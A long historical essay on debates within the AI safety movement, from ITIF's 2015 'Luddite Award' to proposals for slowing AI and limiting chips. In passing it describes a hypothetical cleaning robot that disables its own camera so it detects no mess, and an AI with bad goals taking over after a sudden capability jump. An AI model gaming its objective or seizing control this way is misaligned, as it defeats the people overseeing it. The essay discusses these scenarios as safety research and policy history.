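The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a Washington think tank that campaigns for policies to speed up innovation. On 30 June 2015 it held a panel on whether superintelligent computers threatened humanity. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, told the audience that "the call to action is not, 'Stop doing AI'", as FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reported. He wanted more effort on safety, which received very little compared with the billions of dollars spent each year on making AI more capable. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, agreed that work on safety precautions should be happening now, according to a summary by ITIF (2015).

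Less than six months later, Atkinson's institute nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse for its annual Luddite Award. It defined a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies" (Price, 2015, *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*). In its report on the nominees, the institute accused modern Luddites of wanting a world "largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change" (ITIF, 2015).

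The other nine nominees, announced on 21 December, show how widely ITIF applied the word:

- Campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", meaning weapons that choose their own targets.
- Vermont and other states, for limiting automatic licence plate readers.
- Ohio and other states and localities, for banning red-light cameras.
- California's governor, for vetoing radio tags in driving licences.
- Europe, China and others, for favouring taxi drivers over car-sharing.
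- The American paper industry, for opposing electronic labels.
- Wyoming, for effectively outlawing citizen science.
- The Federal Communications Commission, for limiting innovation in broadband.
- The Center for Food Safety, for fighting genetically modified food.

Most of these are disputes about a single technology or one use of it, and some are about privacy or a threatened trade. According to ITIF, all nine were trying to stop, limit or obstruct something. ITIF nominated the AI alarmists, by contrast, for issuing a warning.

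The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015) quotes ITIF's Atkinson, who argued that doomsday scenarios make it harder for the public and lawmakers to support AI research, and could end all funding except money for controlling AI. He asked what legislator would want to be "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race". He also thought the worry premature because he expected fully autonomous systems to be "more like a century than a decade" away, an estimate that now looks too long.

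The alarmists won with 27 per cent of an open online vote, and ITIF announced the result on 19 January 2016. Atkinson said that "of course" Musk and Hawking were not personally Luddites. He called them pioneers who had nevertheless given "aid and comfort" to a growing neo-Luddite impulse, and granted that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk. A year earlier, ITIF had given the award to four states for stopping Tesla, Musk's company, from selling cars directly to customers.

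Some newspapers then muddled the reason for the award. In the summer of 2015, FLI had published a second open letter, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. ITIF treated this as a separate nomination. But the *Independent* article *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* (Bolton, 2016) included the weapons letter's signatories among the winners and presented that letter as the source of their warnings. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Innovation Group Nominates Elon Musk for ‘2015 Luddite of The Year Award’* reported that Musk had pledged $1 billion "to prevent the proliferation of autonomous robots". Musk and others had actually committed that sum to OpenAI, a new non-profit that planned to build advanced AI.

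Gizmodo distinguished between the two letters and argued that people should be able to warn of danger "without the fear of being branded a Luddite". But even Gizmodo described the first letter, from January, as a warning that AI might escape human control and become an apocalyptic threat, which the letter does not mention. A reader of these accounts could easily conclude that thousands of scientists wanted to ban AI because it might end the world.

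### "Not to slow down AI research"

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who led FLI, published the first full reply three days after the nominations. Both were prominent in the campaign that ITIF had attacked. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) pointed out that thousands of AI researchers had signed the letters, and that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of modern computing and control theory, had also seen problems in superhuman machines. They wrote that if such people were Luddites, "then the word has lost its meaning".

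Pointing to Musk's and Hawking's achievements was a good answer to the insult, but it did not answer what ITIF said in January, because Atkinson had conceded that both men were pioneers. His argument was about the effect of their words on everyone else.

Russell and Tegmark answered that argument too. They pointed out that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the two years of public debate about its risks, and argued that a visible accident would damage public confidence more than research into preventing one would. The investment figures make the funding drought Atkinson warned of look unlikely, though funding might have grown even faster without the alarm. Russell and Tegmark also accused him of suggesting that researchers should hide risks to protect their funding.

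They said the movement's goal was "not to slow down AI research, but to ensure its continuation". This defended their allies by ITIF's own standard, under which slowing AI would have been a fault.

*Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a blog post from the Association for Computing Machinery's magazine Ubiquity, rejected the standard behind the awards. The post first appeared elsewhere in February 2016. Its author argued that some innovations are harmful and that opposing them is no disgrace, and asked whether supporters of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, or of the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, were "all mere Luddites". The author thought some fears, such as those about vaccines, were bogus, but that an honest critic should point out the errors instead of using labels, which curtail the debate.

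That reply would also have answered the charge against someone who wanted to slow AI down. Russell and Tegmark came close to making it when they compared opponents of autonomous weapons to the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons without harming their own fields, but they applied the comparison only to weapons.

BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?* reports that *Nature* joined in that April, attacking ITIF's "fanciful futurism" and defending "legitimate concerns" about AI. In the editorial, *Anticipating artificial intelligence* (2016), the editors granted that nobody could rule out machines improving themselves beyond human control. But they thought it misleading to assume that everyone concerned about AI feared this, and they turned to more immediate risks from existing kinds of AI. This made people with concerns look more reasonable, but it somewhat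 undercut those who worried mainly about the extreme case.

### Engineers who study meltdowns

Russell also made the worry sound normal by comparing it with the everyday work of nuclear scientists. Sophos reported that he wanted AI students to learn to consider human values and objectives the way nuclear fusion researchers consider containment, which is work that nobody calls anti-fusion.

He used a related comparison in November 2016 against Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had signed the January letter. Etzioni's survey of AI researchers had found that 67.5 per cent expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years. Etzioni took this to mean that few experts saw it as a threat, and complained that gloomy predictions often ignored benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents.

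In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, but not whether it was dangerous. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years". They compared the charge of ignoring AI's benefits to accusing nuclear engineers who analyse possible meltdowns of "failing to consider the potential benefits" of cheap electricity. Etzioni responded that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump.

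The comparison is a good answer to the idea that studying a danger means opposing the technology, but it is less reassuring in other respects. Designers of a fusion reactor have to solve containment because the reactor stops working without it, whereas a company may be able to sell an AI system for years before its faults do serious damage. Nuclear power stations also need licences, which regulators can refuse. Russell and Dafoe were defending only the right to study meltdowns and work on preventing them, but if taken further, their comparison supports rules that few advocates were asking for in 2016.

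*The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, published by the Future of Life Institute, includes the belief that the only people worried about AI are "luddites who don't know much about AI". When Russell mentioned this belief at the institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, "the audience laughed loudly". The audience had come to discuss the future of AI, so their laughter shows that they found the label absurd, but it is little evidence of how others saw it.

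The institute's better argument compared safety research to insurance. People buy fire insurance without thinking a fire is likely, and a modest budget for safety research is likewise justified as long as the risk is more than negligible. This greatly lowers the burden of proof, but only because the request is modest, and someone who wants to stop a whole field needs to show much more.

### Making safety part of the job

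Researchers next described the danger in terms that working engineers already used. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Google, and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. The paper set out five problems that could lead to accidents, illustrated them with a cleaning robot, and proposed experiments on each. The robot might knock over a vase because its goal didn't include keeping vases intact, or disable its own camera so that it would detect no mess. Amodei and his co-authors thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without mentioning superintelligence, which tended to make the discussion speculative.

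The table compares the main documents of the period.

| Document | What the authors or signatories wanted | Request about the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's change of name, 2013 | A general name that suited technical research | None |
| Open letter on robust and beneficial AI, 2015 | More research on making AI do what people want | None |
| Open letter on autonomous weapons, 2015 | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons | None, apart from such weapons |
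| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | Experiments on five kinds of accident | None |
| FLI's statement of its position, undated | Support for safety research | Do not impede AI |

The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. The institute thought the best way to win was "not to impede the former, but to accelerate the latter". This resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but without his call to slow dangerous technologies.

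Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, supplied a theory for this approach in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017). He divided the ways of influencing AI researchers into two kinds. Extrinsic measures, such as laws, funding rules and penalties, push researchers towards safe designs whether or not they want to build them. Intrinsic measures make researchers want to build safe designs.

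His central claim was that the second kind of influence affects whether the first succeeds. Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their pets work with almost no enforcement because most owners accept them. A ban on burning the American flag might lead to more burning, since it would turn the act into a protest against the government. An unpopular restriction on AI could similarly backfire. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the danger as researchers looking for ways around the rules.

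Baum therefore wanted advocates to study the social psychology of AI researchers. Advocates could cultivate norms within the field, choose messengers whom researchers respect, and present safety in an appealing way. Among his more practical suggestions, according to the literature review, were enlisting carmakers and the military, which want AI that works safely, and assuring researchers that safety would not threaten their jobs. Advocates could also get researchers to say in public that they care about safety and remind them of it later, in the hope that discomfort at being inconsistent would change their minds.

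FLI, which helped fund the paper, was already doing much of this. Baum's evidence was thin. He acknowledged that there was little research on promoting beneficial AI and borrowed his examples from other fields, and the flag-burning case is a guess about a law that does not exist. He did not conclude that regulation was hopeless. His argument supports preparing researchers for rules before imposing them, which is a reason to start discussing rules early. He also considered stigma useful if it was directed at harmful AI.

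### What the approach gained and gave up

By the end of 2015 the movement had money and respectable supporters. Russell and Tegmark could point to $10 million from Musk for research on keeping AI beneficial and $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation. After 2016 a young researcher could work on AI accidents at a major laboratory without first defending Bostrom. In 2017 FLI brought many of the field's leaders together to endorse the Asilomar AI Principles. The movement would probably have lost most of this support if it had campaigned to slow AI down, since it depended on the goodwill of people who built AI.

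The same list of successes included OpenAI. Russell and Tegmark described its billion dollars in funding as an investment in "beneficial AI research" and arguably the largest AI funding initiative in history. OpenAI later became a leader in the race to build more capable systems. Because advocates had promised not to impede AI, they had no easy way to distinguish funding that made AI safer from funding that sped up its development.

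The promise was easy to make at the time. The median guess at the Puerto Rico conference was that human-level AI would arrive in 2045, so research seemed to have plenty of time to catch up. As AI advanced, the promise became a problem, because anyone who wanted a slowdown would have to contradict the movement's own reassurances. FLI did so in 2023, when it published the open letter asking for a six-month pause.

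The reassurances did not satisfy ITIF either. By 2020 FLI was asking the European Union, in a letter signed by various scientists, not to weaken its planned regulation of AI. ITIF's *EU Policymakers Should Ignore AI Concern Trolls* (2020) called it a popular tactic for alarmists to "paint themselves as advocates of AI", and said their reasoning was as flawed as that of proud, self-described neo-Luddites. ITIF argued that if the signatories really believed AI was such a threat, they should ask governments to stop funding all AI research at universities. This challenge was harder to answer for advocates who thought catastrophe likely than for those who thought it unlikely but possible, who could consistently ask for much less.

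## Why did so few advocates propose slowing AI before 2023?

In December 2015, Russell and Tegmark told ITIF that their movement did not want to slow AI research. Seven years later, the movement still held that position almost entirely. Katja Grace, who led research at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, thought this was a mistake. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she wrote that people who feared extinction from AI had historically "dismissed and ignored" the idea of slowing it.

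Grace parodied the conversations around her. In her parody, some people propose to design "a godlike super-AI of perfect goodness" before anyone builds a bad one, then give up after 15 years of work. When others ask whether they should perhaps try to stop the dangerous kind, they answer that this would mean coordinating many people, and they aren't delusional. Grace did not claim to know that slowing AI would work, but she objected that her colleagues tackled enormous technical obstacles with enthusiasm and stopped thinking when the obstacles were political.

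Grace claimed only that nobody was working to slow AI at the time and calling it that. She counted three things as slowing AI: making the whole field advance less quickly, moving effort from more dangerous work to less dangerous work, and halting some kinds of work until developers could be confident of their safety. She agreed that people already discussed parts of this under other names. Bostrom's differential technological development covers the second of these. Some people planned to coordinate a slowdown later, for instance when a dangerous system was ready for release, and many tried not to speed AI up themselves. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two Oxford researchers, had advised pushing towards a "slow takeoff", a gradual rise from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. Grace suspected that the plain phrase "slowing AI" made people uncomfortable.

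She warned that she had only a "one-person window" into a large community and that conversations might differ in Washington, or elsewhere in Berkeley. Some evidence from further away supports her account. In 2022 someone on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, asked in *Slowing down AI progress?* what the community thought of the idea. They had found only one recent blog post about it. In 2020 Otto Barten, a Dutch engineer, had proposed in *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* that governments hold AGI back until its risks fell below an acceptable level. He wrote that he felt lonely, and that everyone he had met either did not fear AI or trusted in a technical fix and opposed regulation.

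In the discussion under Barten's post, a veteran of the Foresight Institute's circle remembered things differently. He said that plenty of people there had argued for regulation and delay in the 1990s, and that this was often the first thing people suggested when they heard about the risks, especially if they weren't "into" the technology. He was recalling events from more than twenty years earlier and could not remember any names, but if he was right, the idea was available long before 2023.

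### A "quasi-taboo"

Grace took her word for the silence from a pseudonymous writer called lc, who wrote on LessWrong earlier in 2022 of having learned informally that thinking about delaying AI was "quasi-taboo". lc compared the problem with Israel's response to Iran's nuclear programme. Israel builds missile defences, but it also tries to delay the programme with sanctions, sabotage and attempts to win over Iranian scientists. Israeli strategists value delay even though Iran may get the bomb eventually. Many LessWrong readers thought AGI more dangerous than an Iranian bomb, and some had little hope for safety research, so lc argued that they should have valued delay even more.

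lc's own attempt at delay was mild. It consisted of joining the chat server of EleutherAI, a research collective that published open language models, and arguing politely for about an hour that its work was hastening the danger. Some members admitted to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing impressive results. lc thought the conversation had helped but couldn't be sure.

lc seems to have written "taboo" at first and softened the word after readers objected. One of them had been discussing the idea with various people for five years. Another reader did feel inhibited but found the feeling hard to describe, and compared it to being asked by a shop assistant early in the Covid pandemic why anyone needed so many tins. A third felt no inhibition and was surprised that others did. So some people found the subject awkward to raise, though no rule forbade it.

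The replies also suggest some reasons for the awkwardness. One reader had not realised that LessWrong's position was that of "AI Luddites". Another pleaded with everyone not to physically harm AI researchers in the way Israel is alleged to have harmed Iranian scientists. lc had asked only for outreach and nonviolent resistance, but had made an unfortunate analogy to a campaign that includes sabotage.

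### Reasons people gave at the time

In 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander had agreed that it was idiotic to demand bans on AI research. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, published in August 2022, Alexander (2022) reported that readers of his posts on AI safety asked him about slowing AI more than anything else. He asked them to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists all belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. AI was like that, because people worried about AI had founded or funded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and two of the largest safety teams worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI.

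Alexander thought safety advocates should stay friendly with the AI companies, and he judged the case for turning on them "pretty slim, actually". The companies funded good safety research and gave the researchers access to their latest models. He thought a campaign to shame them would do the most harm to the companies most easily shamed, and would let others take the lead, such as Facebook, whose head, Mark Zuckerberg, called warnings about existential risk irresponsible. Alexander also worried that the many AI researchers outside the big companies, who were neutral or friendly towards safety, might come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

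Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had made the point about reputation more bluntly in 2020, in a reply to Barten that Grace later quoted. He expected regulation to fail because voters, politicians and businesses like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He thought that merely trying would make AI researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". This is the plainest statement from before 2023 that the Luddite label was itself a reason not to ask for slower AI. But it was only one of the drawbacks he listed to a policy he expected to fail anyway, and he called his remarks "off-the-cuff". He wanted to persuade researchers first, and wondered whether a law would still be necessary once they agreed.

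Barten had already heard similar objections from Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on AI risk. Kokotajlo thought that a call for postponement would alienate AI researchers, that governments are hard to steer, and that a halt might make later progress more sudden. Barten answered the first objection by suggesting that a separate group do the campaigning. He also expected the threat of postponement to push companies to spend more on safety. According to Barten, Kokotajlo said evidence for this could change his mind.

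Yudkowsky, who had once wanted to build AI as fast as possible, now thought a partial halt would achieve almost nothing. In a passage Grace quotes, he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He thought only a worldwide halt to progress in both computer hardware and software could remove the time limit.

Another participant in the argument over lc's post had opposed calls for a ban for years. This person reasoned that governments struggle to limit fossil fuels even though climate scientists nearly all agree about the danger, while AI had no separate profession like climatology. Most of the acknowledged experts worked in the industry, so it made sense to win them over rather than antagonise them with talk of bans, "at least not yet". The participant changed position after coming to expect AGI around 2030 instead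 of 2040, and after doubting an earlier assumption that a ban would become easier as the danger became more obvious. The account doesn't mention being called anti-technology as a reason for either position.

### Motives people noticed in others

Grace also listed motives she called "less endorsable or less altruistic or more silly", which had come up at least once in her conversations or seemed to her to influence people. Her account is weaker evidence than what Alexander and Byrnes wrote about their own reasoning, but people are unlikely to publish such motives as arguments.

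She thought some people were so grateful for what technology had done that they found it "painful to be superficially on the side of Luddism". Others hoped AI would come soon enough to save them from ageing and death, a reason More had also given against a halt. The phrase "slow down AI" also made people think of terrorism or industrial sabotage, so they dropped the idea before considering duller options, such as companies agreeing on when to hold a model back. And some found building minds too interesting to oppose, or disliked getting in the way of other people's projects.

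Someone who fears the label, as Byrnes did, can still favour a slowdown in private and look for a quiet way to get one, but someone who finds the position itself painful, as Grace describes, may never examine it. Yudkowsky remembered his younger self and the "pretenders to Deep Wisdom" as failing to examine it. Grace answered such people that wanting a technological utopia without a machine likely to kill everyone is about as Luddite as "refusing to have radioactive toothpaste there".

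*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander published by AI Impacts, attributes the lack of such proposals to shared goals rather than fear or pain. It argues that people who build AI and people who try to make it safe both want a technological utopia and think AGI is the best tool for creating it. They disagree about how hard it will be to give the AGI human values. The reply likens safety researchers to environmentalists who scrub sulphur from coal smoke and prevent oil pipeline leaks, but who accept fossil fuels and could easily go on to found a fracking company. Most environmentalists want a different source of energy, or less energy altogether, and AI had few people like them.

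This explains why people worried about AI kept starting AI companies, which the anti-technology label cannot. It also fits a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes, that either people make AGI go well or "we wait for the asteroid to hit". Alexander cited estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of extinction by asteroid at 0.0001 per cent a century and by AI at 10 per cent, which is 100,000 times higher. Alexander allowed that the asteroid might stand for worse threats, such as engineered plagues. Taken literally, Altman's argument makes sense only for someone who already wants AGI for other reasons.

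The best evidence that people hid their views came later. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, had asked many people about pauses and moratoriums. He and a co-writer, Gabe, reported that too many of them wanted progress towards AGI to stop but thought it infeasible. These people asked only for what seemed feasible, because an extreme demand would cost them credibility on the rest. Leahy and Gabe wanted a halt themselves, and their account is a general impression without names or numbers. But it describes advocates who privately wanted more than they asked for, which the texts of the 1990s and early 2000s hardly do. These advocates feared seeming extreme, which would have deterred them even if nobody associated a halt with being anti-technology.

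### The arms race as a game

Alexander and many others relied most on the argument that somebody else would build AI anyway. Grace tested it with a simple game.

In an ordinary arms race, two players each decide whether to build a weapon. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and one who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither built than if both did. Grace added a chance, *p*, that building destroys everyone. If either player builds, both lose 10 units with probability *p*, and otherwise the results are the same as in the ordinary arms race. One player's average results are as follows.

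| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

The upper right entry comes from the expected payoff for a lone builder, who loses 1 by building, then either gains 10 with probability 1 − *p* or loses another 10 with probability *p*. A player who holds back while the other builds loses 10 whether the rival succeeds or disaster strikes.

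If the other player builds, building is better when −1 − 10*p* is greater than −10, which means *p* is below 0.9. If the other player holds back, building is better when 9 − 20*p* is greater than 0, which means *p* is below 0.45. A player should therefore always build when *p* is under 0.45 and never build when it is over 0.9. Between those values, the best move is to copy the other player. Grace worked through the case of *p* = 0.5, where each player loses 6 if both build and nothing if both hold back.

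The thresholds follow from payoffs that Grace made up, so they show only that racing isn't always right, not how dangerous AI must be before racing becomes foolish. If the loss from extinction is 100 units instead of 10, building alone stops being worthwhile at a *p* of about 0.08, while the upper threshold stays at 0.9. The upper threshold stays put because a second builder adds no danger in this game. Once one side builds, everyone faces the same *p*, so the other side may as well compete for whatever survives. If a second builder made both sides more careless, the upper threshold would fall too. Much of the disagreement about racing with China is about whether joining in makes a catastrophe more likely.

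Even in the middle range, both players might prefer mutual restraint and still build out of mild distrust. If *p* = 0.5 and the other player builds with probability *q*, holding back loses 10*q* on average and building loses 1 + 5*q*, so building is the better choice once *q* is above one in five. People who said that coordination was the hard part had a good point, though the difficulty is a reason to work on coordination as well as to despair of it.

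Grace also built a more detailed model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work also protects the other. In one example, AGI without safety work has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and the rival would make somewhat worse use of victory. The best strategy in this example is to put everything into safety and certainly lose the race, because that gets the rival halfway to a safe system, although most people would guess that racing is better. Grace thought the model was probably not very good. But small changes to plausible numbers reversed which strategy was best, and the people telling her that a race was unavoidable had not usually done any calculations.

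### Has anyone held a technology back?

Grace thought the talk of races reflected a belief that technology follows a fixed path. She linked this belief to what Bostrom called the technological completion conjecture in his 2014 book. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

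The conjecture is weaker than the belief. It doesn't specify when technologies will be developed or in what order, so it is consistent with a twenty-year delay and with Bostrom's own policy of developing protective technologies first. Bostrom also describes scientists who respond to any proposed cut to a risky field by insisting that someone will do the work anyway, and Grace reads him as rejecting their argument. She noticed that her colleagues tended to treat any force as either zero or infinite, so they counted a delay that couldn't last forever as no delay at all.

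Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, had been collecting examples of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, and Grace drew on his list. Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years. States gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological "death dust" weapons, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. The American physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

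Maas suspected that the true number of cases is higher, because abandoned plans leave few traces and people later assume they would never have worked. His cases show that restraint has happened before, but they are less useful as a guide to AI. In some, officials thought the technology was too expensive or unlikely to work, and in others they were competing with one another for budgets. Maas pointed out that restraint had been easier where development took a long time and yielded no profitable products along the way, where one institution controlled the work, or where the public found the technology repellent. He thought AI had these features weakly or not at all, and did not yet recommend restraint.

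Grace's own examples partly answer this, because she chose technologies she thought had real economic value, including nuclear power, human cloning, genetically modified food and the recombinant DNA research that biologists paused in the 1970s. American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A for about three decades, while the bacterium killed some 500,000 people a year. This suggests that governments can easily slow valuable research, even when they shouldn't. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that American rules on nuclear power seem to have slowed research well beyond the United States. Countries now building reactors still use designs from before 1970. Restraint in one leading country may therefore spread without a treaty, although none of these technologies offered a rival government the kind of advantage people expect from AI.

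### The case for keeping quiet

Some people had considered slowing AI and decided against it for reasons unrelated to their image. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, gave three such reasons when he commented on a draft of Grace's essay, leaving aside whether a slowdown was feasible.

Shah's main worry was what researchers call an overhang. If developers stop building larger systems while chips and algorithms keep improving, the unused potential accumulates. When somebody starts again, AI could advance suddenly, leaving less chance to notice problems on the way and making it easier for an AI with bad goals to take over. One reply is to hold back chips as well. Another, from Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, is that AI progress compounds, so a small acceleration today can bring the deadline for solving the safety problem much closer. The two sides disagree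 about how much of the progress would continue during a halt, which nobody had measured.

His second reason, which resembled Alexander's, was that public pressure might produce rules that bound companies with safety teams but missed those that dismissed the danger and described their products as mere tools. Barten proposed a treaty that would bind everyone equally. Grace doubted that the builder's attitude mattered much, since being careful helps little if a company cannot control its machine. Alexander had described the choice as one between superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He admitted that he had invented the dates, and that if the real ones were 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might be worth more than a friendlier builder.

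Shah's third reason was that he thought he could use his time better making AI safe than trying to prevent it. That is hard to fault in a skilled researcher, but as Barten had pointed out, it doesn't apply to the great majority of people, who cannot do such research but could argue for a delay. One of Barten's critics reasonably replied that people who can't do research aren't necessarily good at politics.

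Others thought a slowdown would be worth having later. They reasoned that safety researchers might learn ten times as much from a year of experiments on advanced systems as from a year with the systems of 2022, and that governments would be readier to act after a visible accident. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had talked of pausing when superintelligence was near, so that the best mathematicians could study the systems in detail. One of Grace's critics recalled that President Obama's science advisers had looked at Bostrom's book and set it aside because the threat wasn't immediate. A 2016 campaign for a slowdown would have faced the same reaction, and might have used up goodwill that advocates needed later.

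This seems the most persuasive defence of the silence, but it would be stronger if more people had prepared for the later date. When Alexander asked specialists in AI policy what the plan was, they told him things like "I think somebody else is working on the plan". If advocates had expected to ask for a slowdown within a decade or two, they had good reason to work out in advance who would stop, what would count as stopping, and how anyone could check. Grace was mostly asking for this sort of thinking. Another writer who had argued for slowing AI in 2022 looked back a year later in *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, and granted that some of the objections had been sound but thought that many others "in hindsight looked pretty dumb".

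### Six months

According to *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, slowing AI became far more popular among people concerned about AI risk after Grace's essay. But she published the essay three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the sudden fame of chatbots would have changed some minds without it.

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose one if the laboratories would not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk.

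The institute had previously promised not to impede AI, and the letter stayed as close to that promise as a request for a pause allowed. The signatories said they did not want to halt AI development in general, only the race towards ever larger and less predictable models. They looked forward to a flourishing future with AI and proposed a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had and adapt to them. Like Grace, they pointed out that society had paused other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning. Someone could sign the letter and still feel pro-technology. Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. A week later, in *Time* magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt.

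No leading laboratory paused. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. People who had called a slowdown infeasible could feel they had been right, at least about a voluntary one.

The prediction that AI researchers would turn on the safety movement was less accurate. Some prominent researchers attacked the letter, but others had signed it. In May the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined Bengio and Hinton in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not mention slowing down. They might have been much less willing to sign in 2016, before systems like GPT-4 made the danger easier to believe in.

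## How did limits on computer hardware become a respectable proposal?

Limiting chips as well as training would address Rohin Shah's worry about an overhang, the sudden leap that might follow a pause. A few people had suggested something like this since at least 2008, but almost nobody took it up for more than a decade. To stay ahead of China, the United States now restricts who may use large numbers of advanced AI chips. But critics still accuse AI risk advocates of asking for a dystopia when they propose similar controls to prevent a catastrophe.

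### Why chips are easier to control than code

Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Data and algorithms are information, and anyone who has them can copy them for almost nothing. Compute comes from chips, which somebody has to make, ship, house and supply with electricity. AI companies buy Nvidia's H100 chips by the thousand, at about $40,000 each. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns.

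Chips are also easy to count, and an inspector who knows how many a company has can estimate the largest system it could have trained, without seeing its code. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a company gets 40 per cent of that in practice, one chip does about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to notify the government of runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a run of that size would keep about 32,000 of these chips busy for three months.

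Compute governance, the policy field that grew out of this observation, covers everything from keeping a register of chips to hardware restraint.

### "And who would want to slow down Moore's law?"

Early proposals targeted Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The computer scientist Anthony Berglas made one of the bluntest. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (Berglas, 2008), he argued that a computer as good at programming as people are could program a copy of itself, and that the resulting rise in intelligence would probably destroy humanity. He wanted governments to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones. He later dropped the idea because he no longer believed anyone could restrict hardware effectively.

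Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, and Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist at Oxford, gave a better reason to care about chips. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) doubted the popular forecast that human-level AI would arrive within a couple of decades of computing power comparable to the brain's becoming cheap. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) wrote that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 without an equally radical improvement in AI. Progress might depend on rare insights that more researchers could not speed up.

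They then compared two cases. If hardware limits AI progress, the first human-level system will run on the biggest computer its makers can afford, with little capacity left for copies, and AI will then improve only about as fast as chips do. If software is the obstacle, chips will already be more powerful than necessary when it is overcome. If the missing insight comes ten years late and computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the same budget will run 32 copies on the first day. Sandberg thought a sudden jump like this was especially dangerous because society would be unprepared and whoever was ahead would be tempted to skimp on safety.

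Sandberg saw that this gives a reason to slow progress in chips. He listed "perhaps even deliberate slowing of Moore's law" among the precautions against a late breakthrough, then asked, without answering, "And who would want to slow down Moore's law?" He said the difficulty was that nobody maintains expensive protections against something that seems unlikely. The two measures he went on to discuss both involved speeding something up. One was to remove the software obstacles early, and the other was to hasten brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to think.

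The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen worried that emulated brains might be an existential risk. In his 2012 essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, he argued that emulation needs enormous computing power, which depends on Moore's law continuing, and that this depends on factories so expensive that few companies can build them. Regulating those factories globally could therefore delay emulation. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. Some twenty could make chips with features 130 nanometres wide, an old standard, but only five could make them at 22 or 20.

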